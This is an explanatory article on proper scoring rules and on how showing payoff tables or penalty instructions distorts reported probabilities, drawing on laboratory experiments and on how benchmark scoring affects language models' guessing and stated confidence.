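# How framing and instructions around scores distort reported uncertainty

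## How probability reports are scored

Economists, weather services and AI developers often need a person or a language model to estimate a probability, such as the chance of rain tomorrow or the chance that an answer is right. They judge the estimate with a scoring rule, a formula that turns the stated probability and the eventual outcome into points or money. Respondents who know something about the formula may adjust the probability they report to suit it. The wording of the question and earlier coaching or training can also change the reported probability, even when the respondent's actual opinion stays the same.

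In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) gave University of Pittsburgh students a task that makes the problem easy to see. A random draw picks a red or a blue urn, and the student knows the odds, for instance that red has an 80% chance. The student then states the chance that the urn is red. The stated number determines the chance of winning an $8 prize if the urn is red and the chance if it is blue, and the screen shows both. The table lists some of these pairs. Its last column, which the standard screen left out, gives the overall chance of winning when red has an 80% chance.

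| Reported chance of red | Chance of prize if red | Chance of prize if blue | Overall chance of prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A student who lowers the reported probability of red from 80% to 70% scores 5 percentage points less if the urn is red and 15 more if it is blue. Because red is four times as likely as blue, the student loses 4 points on average from the red case and gains 3 from the blue case, a net loss of 1 point. Many students still hedged this way in an experiment described in the next section. One of them wrote afterwards, "I generally erred on the side of caution when picking the urns."

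### Belief, report and score

The student's belief is 80%, because the experimenters supplied that figure, but the student's report is 70%. The score is the pair of winning chances that comes with the report. Distortion here means a gap between belief and report caused by how someone asked for the report or scored it.

Outside the laboratory, a forecaster who says 70% may believe 70%, or may believe 80% and be hedging, and researchers can't tell which from the number alone. Danz and colleagues told their students the probability to avoid this problem. With a language model, researchers must also decide what counts as its belief. They use stand-ins, such as the probabilities the model computes for the words of its answer, and compare those with the confidence it writes out.

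Meteorologists worried long before economists did that scoring could distort forecasts. Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that a forecaster under a bad scoring system may end up "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather. Brier wanted a score that could not push the forecaster in any undesirable direction.

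### Proper scoring rules

Write p for the belief, q for the report, and x for the outcome, with x = 1 if the event happens and x = 0 if it does not. A rule S(q, x) gives the respondent an expected score of

p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0).

The rule is proper if no report earns a higher expected score than q = p, and strictly proper if every other report earns a lower one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) states the same condition for forecasts of any kind, including whole distributions over temperatures or prices.

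The students' payment table comes from the quadratic rule, S(q, x) = 1 − (x − q)². Its expected score is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p + 2pq − q².

The derivative of the expected score with respect to the report q is 2p − 2q, where p is the belief. It equals zero only at q = p, and the second derivative is −2, so the expected score is highest when the report matches the belief. For a belief of 0.8, a report of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.84, and a report of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.51 = 0.83.

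Reporting your true belief p gives an expected score (p − q)² higher than reporting q. A report that is 10 points off therefore lowers expected winnings by one hundredth of the prize, whatever the belief, and a report that is 20 points off lowers them by four hundredths. Truthful reports do best on average, but small errors reduce the average very little, even when they greatly change the chance of winning under a particular outcome. Danz and colleagues give the example of a person who is 99% sure of one color and reports 89%. The chance of winning rises from 2% to 21% if the unlikely color comes up, and falls from 99.99% to 98.79% if the likely one does.

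Switching to another formula does not fix this. *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture notes by the economist Healy, compares scoring rules at the belief where each gives the weakest local incentive for honesty. It shows that the quadratic rule's weakest incentive is the strongest among rules whose scores stay between 0 and 1. Another such rule can strengthen the incentive for some beliefs only by weakening it for others.

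Brier's original score is the same rule on a different scale. It adds the squared errors over all the categories and averages over occasions, so with two categories, rain and no rain, each forecast contributes 2(x − q)². Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, the worst possible. Later writers often drop the factor of two. Writers also differ on whether higher scores are better. Gneiting and Raftery treat a score as a reward to maximize, but according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work treats it as a loss to minimize, as with the Brier score.

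The other widely used rule is logarithmic. The respondent scores log q if the event happens and log(1 − q) if it does not. The expected score is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), its derivative is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), and setting that to zero again gives q = p. The rules differ at the extremes, because under the logarithmic rule a respondent who gives an event a probability of 0 and then sees it happen scores minus infinity. The rule therefore cannot fit a scale from 0 to 1 unless it is altered. Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word of existing text, uses the logarithmic rule with its sign reversed. The training program minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next.

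Other rules that look just as sensible can reward exaggeration. Suppose the score is the probability placed on what happened, so a report of q earns q if the event occurs and 1 − q if it doesn't. For a respondent who believes the event has probability p, the expected score is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q, which is linear in q. A respondent who believes 0.8 does best by reporting 1, which has an expected score of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for the honest report. Counting right and wrong calls is less harmful but also less informative. If respondents get a point whenever the side they rated more likely occurs, every report above 0.5 earns the same score. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, because an honest report gets the best expected score but an exaggerated one can match it.

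A theorem usually credited to the statistician Leonard Savage covers all these cases. It concerns the curve of an honest respondent's expected score plotted against their belief, p. Some technical conditions aside, a rule is strictly proper exactly when this curve is strictly convex and the expected score for each fixed report, plotted the same way, is the line tangent to the curve at that report. For the quadratic rule, the curve is 1 − p + p². A respondent who believes p but reports another value gets an expected score on that value's tangent line, which lies below the curve at p.

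### Paying in chances of a prize

Everything so far assumes that the respondent wants the highest average score. This is doubtful when the score is paid in money, because most people will accept a slightly lower average payment to avoid a bad result. Suppose a person's satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, and they are paid the quadratic score in dollars. If their belief is 0.8, reporting 0.8 yields an expected satisfaction of about 0.904, while reporting 0.74 yields 0.907, which is close to the best available. So this person will report a number closer to 0.5 than their belief, even if they understand the rule perfectly and make no errors.

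Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, worked out the biases in reported probabilities for every proper scoring rule and every risk-averse respondent. They also examined how these biases change when the payments grow, when the respondent already has a financial stake in the event, and when the respondent can offset the prediction with another action. The distortions they found were complex, so an experimenter could not remove them by subtracting a single shift.

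Healy lists three remedies. The experimenter can keep the payments very small so that risk hardly matters, measure each person's attitude to risk and correct the reports afterwards, or pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. The third became the standard in economics laboratories. Roth and Malouf suggested paying in lottery tickets in 1979, and Allen proposed a version of the method for single events in 1987. Hossain and Okui (2009) gave the method its name and a general proof in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*.

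Under the binarized scoring rule, the respondent reports q, and once the outcome x is known, a computer draws a random number k between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The respondent wins a prize if the squared error (x − q)² is smaller than k, which happens with probability 1 − (x − q)², the quadratic score. Because the only possible results are prize or no prize, expected satisfaction is the chance of winning multiplied by the value of the prize, plus a constant, whatever the shape of the satisfaction curve. Cautious people and gamblers should therefore both want the highest chance of winning, and the derivation for the quadratic rule shows that they get it by reporting q = p.

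The proof still assumes that the respondent prefers winning to losing, holds beliefs that behave like probabilities, and has no outside stake in the event. It does not require strict expected utility theory, and Hossain and Okui extend the result to some rival accounts of choice. The assumption that matters most in practice is what Healy calls subjective-objective reduction, which means that the respondent combines a personal belief (80% red) with the stated chances of winning (96% if red, 36% if not) into one overall chance (84%). The students had to calculate this figure themselves.

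Early evidence on whether people do this was mixed. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui (2013) acknowledge an earlier experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink in which lottery payments produced behavior further from risk neutrality than money did. In their own tests, reports came closer to the true probability under the binarized rule than under the quadratic rule with money. That result shows an improvement over an older method, but not that people report the truth. Danz and colleagues investigated whether they do. They call a method behaviorally incentive compatible only if real people, and not just the ideal maximizers assumed in the proof, respond to its incentives with honest reports.

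### The exam version

Many tests never ask for a probability. They ask for an answer and allow the candidate to leave the question blank. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and a blank earns 0. A candidate with probability c of being right expects

c − L(1 − c)

from answering. This is above zero exactly when c > L/(1 + L). Call that threshold t. A penalty of 1 gives t = 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. With L = 3, a candidate who is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one who is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2.

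*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to language models and gives a second way to write it. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and a blank t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version, so the best strategy is the same under both. The wording of the instructions differs, however. With t = 0.75, a model can be told either that it loses 3 points for an error or that it earns 75% credit for a blank.

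With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than leaving the answer blank. Plain accuracy, the usual headline figure for a language model, has no such penalty. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answered nearly every question and more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

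An answer on an exam with one fixed threshold shows only that c was above t, but varying the threshold reveals c itself. Suppose the respondent first names a number q, a computer then draws t at random between 0 and 1, and the question counts as answered whenever q is above t. If a blank earns t, the average score is 1 − (1 − q)²/2 for a right answer and (1 − q²)/2 for a wrong one. This is again a quadratic rule, with half the penalty for misreporting, (p − q)²/2. Someone who answers honestly at every threshold has therefore in effect stated a probability.

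Healy describes a payment method for people built on the same arithmetic. The respondent makes 100 choices between "the prize if the event happens" and "the prize with an r% chance", for r from 1 to 100, and one row chosen at random determines the payment. An honest respondent chooses the event while r% is below their own probability and the lottery after that. Any other plan gives the respondent the worse option on some row. The respondent never has to average the two halves of a payment table, so the method doesn't need the reduction assumption.

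### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is a property of a whole series of reports, whereas a score can be computed for a single report or averaged over many. Under the statistician Philip Dawid's definition, which Kalai and colleagues use, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster gives.

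Calibration is easier to achieve than it sounds. Brier observed that a forecaster who can't tell which days are more likely to be rainy should report the long-run frequency of rain every time. Those reports will be calibrated, but they won't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. For example, suppose four forecasters predict rain over the same 100 days, 30 of them rainy.

| Forecaster | Reports | What happened | Average quadratic score |
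|---|---|---|---|
| Same figure daily | 30% on 100 days | Rain on 30 | 0.79 |
| Honest sorter | 90% on 20 days, 15% on 80 | Rain on 18 of the 20 and 12 of the 80 | 0.88 |
| Hedger | 80% on the same 20 days, 25% on the same 80 | As above | 0.87 |
| Overclaimer | 100% on the same 20 days, 0% on the same 80 | As above | 0.86 |

The forecaster who repeats 30% and the honest sorter are both perfectly calibrated. They differ in discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. The sorter's average forecast is 60% on rainy days and about 17% on dry ones, while the repeater's is 30% on both. The hedger and the overclaimer sort the days as well as the honest sorter but are miscalibrated, because the hedger pulls forecasts toward the middle and the overclaimer overstates confidence. Both still score better than the repeater under the quadratic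 rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the overclaimer's score would be minus infinity, because it rained on 12 days when the overclaimer forecast a 0% chance of rain.

Gneiting and Raftery use the term sharpness for how concentrated forecasts are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes, so a forecaster can increase it by overclaiming. They therefore recommend maximizing sharpness only subject to calibration. Calibration alone is not enough either. A language model that attaches "60% confident" to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reports don't help a user decide which answers to check.

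### Where a language model meets its scoring

The students had a payment table on the screen. A language model has such a table only if someone includes it in the input text, but scoring can affect the model even when that text doesn't mention it.

A system prompt is a block of instructions that a developer places before the user's conversation. The model receives it as input with every request, so a sentence such as "wrong answers lose three points" can change the reply immediately, without changing the model itself. The question can also include that sentence. Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" when it makes clear to the test-taker how errors and blanks are scored. For a model, a scoring rule stated in the input is the closest equivalent to the students' payment table.

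A grader rubric is a set of written criteria that a person or another model uses to mark a finished answer. Normally only the grader sees it. A penalty that appears only in the rubric is, as Kalai and colleagues put it, invisible to the model being graded, which cannot adjust to a threshold that isn't in its input. Rubrics still affect models in the longer run, because developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by the marks that models receive. If "I don't know" earns no marks, developers tend to select models that guess.

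A reinforcement-learning reward is a number that a program, a person or a separate model assigns to an output during training. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that outputs with high rewards become more common. The reward is not ordinarily part of the model's input. Thousands of small adjustments give the model a tendency to guess or to hold back, rather than information about a rule. Some developers build a scoring rule such as Brier's into the reward, as the section on reinforcement learning describes.

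A model can therefore read about its scoring only in the system prompt or the question, either of which may include a copied rubric. Any description of the reward in that text may be accurate or false, and it works differently from the reward itself. It can also conflict with the reward used in training. For example, a prompt may offer 75% credit for a blank answer to a model that never received credit for one in training. The formulas in this section don't predict whether the prompt or the training will affect the answer more.

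## Deciding what to tell people about the scoring

An experimenter who has chosen a scoring rule still has to decide how much of it to explain to participants. The traditional advice was to explain all of it. Savage, quoted by Healy, wrote in 1971 that "the subject must understand the scoring rule" and recommended using a vivid table or graph. Danz and colleagues surveyed about 30 papers that used the binarized scoring rule and found that roughly 70% gave participants some of the actual numbers. In their own experiment, students who saw the numbers reported less truthfully than those who did not. However, *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel's study at Ohio State University, found mostly truthful answers to easy questions with and without the numbers.

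### The Pittsburgh experiment

Danz and colleagues recruited about 60 students for each version of their task with the red and blue urns. Every student played ten rounds. Each round began with the screen showing the chance that the red urn was in play (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%), and the student estimated that chance on a slider from 0 to 100. The student then gave a second estimate after seeing a ball from the urn and a third after seeing another. Two of the ten rounds counted for payment, and one estimate from each determined the chance of winning $8. The first estimate is the most revealing, because the student only has to copy the number on the screen. The researchers called any other first estimate a false report.

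Students in every version were told that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. Students with full information also read a description of the payment rule, saw how moving the slider changed their chance of winning under each urn, and learned after each round what chance they had earned. The no-information version left out these extra details. Students in that version could ask for them at the end, and one of the 60 did.

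The table shows how often the first estimate was false. The last two columns exclude chances of 50% and the few reports on the wrong side of 50%.

| What students learned | All chances | Chance of 50% | Other chances | Moved toward 50% | Moved toward nearer end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Full information and a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
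| Verbal description of the rule | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| No quantitative information | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Feedback only, rounds 1–2 | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback only, rounds 9–10 | 34.2% | 25.5% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |

The payoff numbers barely changed the rate of false reports when the stated chance was 50%, but raised it from 20.3% to 52.8% for the other chances. Few of these false reports were accidental. The average false report under full information was about 17 percentage points off, and the pattern held when the researchers ignored errors of up to 5 points. Only 15% of the students with full information copied the stated chance correctly in all ten rounds, compared with half of those without it.

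Danz and colleagues call the main pattern center bias, which means reporting a probability closer to 50% than the one a person believes or was given. Seeing the payoff numbers raised students' false reports toward 50% from 5.8% to 28.3%, whereas the rise in the other direction, from 10.8% to 17.2%, could be chance. The evidence within the full-information group alone is much weaker and only suggestive, since the gap between 28.3% and 17.2% narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The later estimates, which students had to work out from the colors of the balls, also showed center bias. When the correct answer was neither close to 50% nor close to certainty, students with full information answered exactly 50% four times as often as students without it (11.6% against 2.9%).

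The calculator version tested whether students were failing to do the arithmetic. A student could enter a belief and see the overall chance of winning for each possible report, which confirmed that the honest report was best. False reports no longer leaned toward 50%, but they remained common. By comparing the versions, the researchers estimated that, for chances other than 50%, about 38% of false reports were unrelated to the payoff numbers, 25% came from failing to combine the two chances of winning, and 37% came from something else about the incentives. The 25% figure is probably too low because it assumes that the calculator eliminated the arithmetic problem. Students who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking benefited more from the calculator, which suggests that it didn't eliminate the problem for everyone.

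Describing the scoring in words did little harm. Students learned that the computer would draw two random numbers between 0 and 100. If the urn was red, they won when their report was above the smaller number, and if it was blue, they won when their report was below the larger one. This gives the same chances of winning as the payment table, and a mathematically minded student could have reconstructed the table from it. The rate of false reports stayed at 24.5%, with no clear pull toward 50%.

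The feedback version started with the same instructions as the no-information version, but after each round it showed students their chance of winning, given the urn actually used. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Danz and colleagues present this as further evidence of center bias, but their breakdown fits that description poorly. In the last two rounds, 27.5% of reports for chances other than 50% (19 of 69) had moved toward the nearer end of the scale, and only 8.7% (6 of 69) toward the center. These counts are too small to support much on their own.

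The difference has a plausible explanation, though. A student who reports 80% and then sees that the urn was red learns that the report earned a 96% chance of winning, and can guess that a higher report would have earned more. The red urn comes up four times out of five, so the student seldom sees how much a higher report lowers the chance of winning when the urn is blue. The full-information screen shows the chances of winning for both urns at once, including the unpleasantly low one. Payoff numbers may push reports in either direction, depending on which numbers people see.

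Danz and colleagues also ran a version without the question about beliefs. They offered 162 participants a choice of 11 pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red and one blue ticket, with the same chances of winning as in the payment table. Participants knew that the red ticket had a 20% or 30% chance of being the one that counted. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. At 20%, about 51% chose a pair whose two tickets had more similar chances than those in the best pair, and 20% chose a more lopsided pair. At 30%, the figures were 38% and 19%. Misunderstanding a question about beliefs can't explain these choices, because participants weren't asked one. However, they also received no hint about which pair was best, and their choices were more scattered than the reports in the main experiment.

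In a later review in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson classify the ticket choice as a direct test of incentives and comparisons such as full versus no information as an indirect test. They conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs are not behaviorally incentive compatible.

### Why payoff numbers might change a report

Small misreports reduce the average chance of winning so little that a student needs hardly any reason to make one, and the payment table provides a reason. As the report q goes up, the chance of winning rises at the rate 2(1 − q) if the urn is red and falls at the rate 2q if it is blue. At an honest report of 80%, lowering the report slightly therefore gains 4 points under blue for every point it loses under red. The ratio is 1.5 to 1 at 60% and 99 to 1 at 99%.

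Healy points out that every strictly proper rule with a smooth payment curve has this ratio. An honest report is best only if the gain on the unlikely outcome and the loss on the likely one balance when each is weighted by its probability, so the unweighted gain has to be larger. A designer can hide the imbalance or display it differently but cannot remove it by choosing another such rule.

If people respond to the visible gain, they should shift their reports further toward 50% when the stated chance is further from 50%. Danz and colleagues found this pattern when they modeled each report as a weighted average of the true chance and 50%. The weight on 50% was about 29% for chances of 20% and 80%, and about 15% for chances of 30% and 70%.

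That result doesn't establish the students' motive. Some may understand the table and still dislike having a low chance of winning under one of the urns. One wrote that answering 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of winning whichever urn came up, and added, "When I felt daring, I would move my guesses a little bit." Others may see a gain of 15 points and a loss of 5 and never multiply them by the chances of blue and red. Both groups submit the same number, but a calculator should help only the students who skipped the multiplication.

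Economists used to blame risk aversion for reports near 50%, which made sense when they paid people money for their scores. Armantier and Treich worked out the theory of these biases and also ran an experiment. According to Healy, people in it reported low probabilities as too high and high ones as too low, as the theory predicts for risk-averse people. Reports varied more when people had no incentive. Paying money therefore seems to reduce noise but introduce a bias.

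Money also creates a different kind of hedging when respondents have something riding on the event. Suppose someone believes an event has a 50% chance, will receive $1 if it happens, and is also paid the quadratic score in dollars. If this person's satisfaction grows with the square root of total income, the best report is about 41%. The score is worth more to them when they don't receive the dollar, so they shift the report toward that case and away from 50%. Such hedging may be modest in practice. Healy describes the amount that Armantier and Treich observed across tasks as "very little."

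Risk aversion can't fully explain the false reports in Pittsburgh, because students there played for a fixed prize. Danz and colleagues also measured each student's attitude to risk, and it did not predict false reports. They then repeated the comparison online, using the quadratic rule to pay participants in money. False reports were again more common with full information (39.2%) than without it (25.6%), and risk attitudes again did not predict them. Some of the caution that earlier researchers attributed to risk aversion may have been a reaction to the payment table.

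Even so, the binarized rule has outperformed the money version in experiments. Hossain and Okui found this, and Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, confirmed it by assigning different people to the two payment methods.

### A study whose conclusion changed

Small distortions matter when researchers use the reports to explain something else. Danz and colleagues illustrated this by repeating a 2007 study in which Muriel Niederle and Vesterlund asked why women enter competitions less often than men. Participants added pairs of two-digit numbers for two minutes at a time. They first earned a fixed payment per correct answer, then competed in a four-person tournament where only the winner earned money, and then chose which of the two schemes to work under. In the original study, men chose the tournament more often than women who performed equally well, and men's greater confidence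 explained part of the difference.

The analysis of the new version included 142 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They estimated their chances of having finished first, second, third and fourth, and the binarized rule determined their pay. Only one of the two groups saw the chances of winning attached to each possible report.

| | Without payoff numbers | With payoff numbers |
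|---|---|---|
| Men's extra confidence in having come first | 15 points | 4 points |
| Women's lower rate of entering the tournament | 26 points | 36 points |
| The same gap after accounting for confidence | 15 points | 38 points |

A researcher with only the left-hand column would agree with the original study, while one with only the right-hand column would conclude that men and women were about equally confident and that women simply disliked competing. Center bias can produce this change. If a fraction α of people report a central value whatever they believe, the difference between any two groups' average reports shrinks to 1 − α of its true size. The part of the confidence gap that disappears from the reports then looks like a difference in taste for competition. When the researchers artificially moved beliefs in the left-hand group toward the center, they got results like those on the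 right.

The groups had only 74 and 68 people. The two confidence gaps differ by 11 points, and the published standard errors imply a margin of about 8 points on that difference, so it could be due to chance. The result is more credible because the theory predicted its direction and a separate study of 263 people, which asked only for their most likely rank, matched the left-hand column.

### Listening to pairs decide

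A false answer to a very easy question is hard to interpret. Someone who is told the chance is 80% and then asked for it may suspect a trick. Healy and Kagel therefore put people in pairs, required each pair to submit a single number, and read the chat messages they used to agree on it. Anyone who wanted to report a false number to win more often would have to propose this to their partner.

The participants, all from Ohio State's subject pool, answered 11 questions alone and 11 in pairs. Some questions had an obvious answer, some required difficult calculations, and some were matters of opinion. A group of 122 people worked under the binarized rule and saw their chances of winning. Another 122 used a price list, making 100 choices between the event and a lottery. A group of 63 received no payoff details, and a later group of 60 worked under an improper linear rule. The table gives the percentage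 of correct answers to two easy questions, one about a jar in which 12 of the 20 marbles were red and one about a fair coin.

| | Binarized rule | Price list | No details | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jar (60%), alone | 96.6% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| Jar (60%), in pairs | 100% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Coin (50%), alone | 84.8% | 91.5% | 93.7% | 79.7% |
| Coin (50%), in pairs | 93.1% | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |

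On the jar question, people under the binarized rule did at least as well as people who knew nothing about the payoffs. They did somewhat worse on the coin, but the messages suggest confusion more than strategy. In one pair, a partner insisted that heads is always more likely, and the two compromised on 55%. In another pair, which used the price list, someone who was taking a statistics course persuaded the partner to answer 49%.

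Two people independently coded the messages for signs that a pair was comparing payoffs or departing from a belief it had stated. Under the binarized rule, 18 of the 61 pairs did at least one of these, compared with 5 of 61 under the price list and none of the 31 pairs without payoff details. Even those pairs did so rarely. In 671 answers under the binarized rule, the coders found 8 departures from a stated belief, only one of them on an easy question. Healy and Kagel remark that people turned to the payoff figures when they were "clueless."

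One of these cases involved the capital of Australia. A pair had settled on a 90% chance that students at a prestigious university would know it, but submitted 100% after noticing that the chance of winning shown for that report was higher. That figure was their chance of winning if they were right, and it rose by less than 1 point. Their chance if they were wrong fell from about 15% to about 6%. The pair deliberately shaded their report, but away from 50% and to their own disadvantage. The feedback in Pittsburgh may have led students to do the same.

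The most surprising result comes from the linear rule, which rewards exaggeration because it pays according to the probability placed on what happened. For the jar, answering 100% instead of the honest 60% raises the chance of winning from 52% to 60%. That gain is far larger than the loss from a moderate lie under the binarized rule, and the screen displayed the payoffs the same way under both rules. Yet nearly 90% of individuals and all 30 pairs told the truth. Of the six individuals who didn't, only two gave the profitable answer. The coin question is less informative because every answer to it wins half the time.

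Healy and Kagel conclude that people are not very sensitive to these incentives and seem to dislike lying. That conclusion weakens the arguments both for and against the binarized rule. If people report honestly even when lying would earn them more, a proper rule may do little to make them honest.

Error rates on difficult questions were high in every condition. When pairs had to revise the chance that a marble they had seen came from a particular jar, 60% got it wrong under the binarized rule, 54% under the price list and 73% without payoff details. On a question about the average result of a simple spinner, pairs without details did best, with 18% wrong compared with 46% under the binarized rule. In earlier slides based on fewer people, Healy and Kagel suggested that payoff details distract people on easy problems and help them concentrate on hard ones. The spinner result doesn't fit that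 explanation neatly. An abstract for a talk Healy gave at the University of Queensland offers a simpler explanation, that people make mistakes and often never form a precise belief.

### Reconciling the two experiments

The Ohio State experiment was not a repeat of the Pittsburgh one, and Healy and Kagel explicitly ask readers not to say that the earlier paper fails to replicate. Their easy probability questions had answers of 50% and 60%, where shading is least tempting. Under the standard payment table, someone who believes 60% and reports 50% gains 11 points if the unlikely outcome occurs and loses 9 if the likely one does, compared with 15 and 5 for shading 80% to 70%. Danz and colleagues also found that payoff numbers had no effect at 50%, and they did not test 60%. The Ohio State version of the binarized rule made shading even less tempting because it was rescaled to match the average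 payment under the price list, and the formula in Healy's notes halves the payoff differences between reports.

Healy and Kagel put more emphasis on the interface. Pittsburgh students clicked on a slider, while Ohio State participants typed a number. A slider makes exact answers harder, and the true probability on the Pittsburgh screen may have been too small to stand out beside the changing payoff numbers. Imprecise clicking alone can't explain the main result, because the students without payoff numbers used the same slider and gave far fewer false reports. But the slider could have made the payoff numbers more distracting, since they changed with every movement. No experiment described here varied only whether people used a slider or typed a number.

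In a follow-up with about 500 American adults online, the Ohio State researchers varied where the payoff details appeared. Two versions used the binarized rule and two used the price list, with the details either on every decision screen or only in the instructions. A fifth version gave no details. The researchers report that results were sensitive to the interface, and they recommend keeping the details off the decision screens. According to Healy, 86% of participants passed a three-question comprehension test when the binarized payoffs appeared on every screen, compared with 95% when they appeared only in the instructions and 98% with no details.

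Researchers have not yet repeated the original experiment on a useful scale. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the center bias by reanalyzing the Pittsburgh data. This makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but it doesn't show whether other people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to test 140 people with questions about the UK National Lottery, but recruited at a conference and ended up with only 8 participants.

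Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, argues that people's reports drift toward an uninformative default set by the design of the question, even when the incentives work both in theory and in practice. This drift could explain some of the false reports that Pittsburgh students gave without seeing any payoffs, even if those students were neither hedging nor confused about pay. It could explain the difference between the Pittsburgh groups only if the payoff display changed the default or made people rely on it more.

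The Pittsburgh comparison remains good evidence that payoff numbers can cause false reports, because the researchers randomly varied the information and little else. It is weaker evidence that people hedge deliberately. The Ohio State chats show that deliberate shading happens, but seldom on easy questions close to 50%. Whether it becomes common at 80% or 95% is still unknown, and the obvious way to find out would be to have pairs discuss those probabilities.

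### Online respondents

University students sit through long instructions more patiently than most people who answer questions online. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, randomly assigned 470 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to a flat fee, the binarized rule or a method based on the same choice as the price list. In this last method, the computer draws a random number. If the respondent's report is at least as high as the number, the bonus depends on whether the statement is true. Otherwise, the respondent enters a lottery with the number as the percentage chance of winning. The researchers knew about the Pittsburgh results, so they explained the two bonus rules mostly in words and simply assured people that accurate reports were best.

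For events such as die rolls, 61.6% of answers were exactly right under the binarized rule, 59.5% with the flat fee and 53.6% with the random-number method. These differences could be due to chance. But the incentives seemed to help people without a college degree, who did about as well under either method as graduates did with a flat fee. Skill with numbers mattered much more than the incentives. Among otherwise similar people on a flat fee, those with low scores on a numeracy test were right 43 percentage points less often.

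The binarized rule had a clearer effect on questions about political and historical facts, where it produced the opposite of center bias. Compared with a flat fee, it reduced the share of answers at exactly 50% by about 9 percentage points when people judged their own knowledge and 14 when they judged whether another participant knew the answer. People were also about 9 points more likely to be on the correct side of 50%. Burdea and Woon suggest that an incentive encourages people to work out an opinion when they might otherwise answer 50% to save effort. A report of 50% can therefore reflect hedging, real uncertainty or a refusal to think about the question, and incentives can reduce such refusals while increasing hedging.

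The same researchers and a third colleague later got less favorable results when they compared the two incentive methods with simply asking (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026, *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*). Both methods took more time and effort, and neither clearly improved accuracy. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than simply asking, and the random-number method increased errors by less. Good probabilistic reasoning helped people under the random-number method but not under the binarized rule. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary on the blog of the project's research center, adds that people who found the random-number method difficult often tried harder and became more accurate, while those who struggled with the binarized rule did not.

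### Withhold, summarize or show the table

An experimenter who withholds the payoff numbers can still tell people, truthfully, that honest reports give them the best chance of winning. In Pittsburgh this produced the fewest false reports, and it takes the least time. Danz and colleagues are nevertheless uneasy about it. Economists pay participants so that the payments will guide their answers, which can't happen if participants don't know the payment rule. The approach also requires participants to trust the assurance, because they can't check it. Its effect may not last over repeated questions, since people who learn their winnings after each round gradually discover the rule. Finally, the assurance has to be true, and it may not be for a cautious person paid in money.

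Experimenters can avoid most of these problems with a summary that explains how the computer decides who wins and says that honesty is the best strategy, while leaving the table of chances off the decision screen. The two research groups disagree about why people misreport, but both have evidence supporting something like this approach. In Pittsburgh, the verbal description raised false reports only slightly above the no-information level. Healy and Kagel recommend using the price list, explaining it only in the instructions, and telling people that the truth maximizes their expected earnings. The price list lets people check the argument for honesty one choice at a time, although it penalizes misreports only half as heavily as the binarized rule. Burdea and Woon presented the underlying idea as a random draw instead of a list, and their participants found that version the hardest to understand.

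Showing the full table, which lets respondents verify the promise about honesty, is easiest to defend when they have a right to know exactly how they will be paid or judged, or when they will answer so many questions that they will learn the rule anyway. The experimenter should include a calculator that gives the overall chance of winning, which removed the lean toward 50% in Pittsburgh, and should make the question more prominent than the payoffs. Some false reports will remain, and a comparison group that doesn't see the table would show how many. The experimenter has to plan for this group from the start, because Danz and colleagues could not recover the undistorted result in the competition study from the distorted reports.

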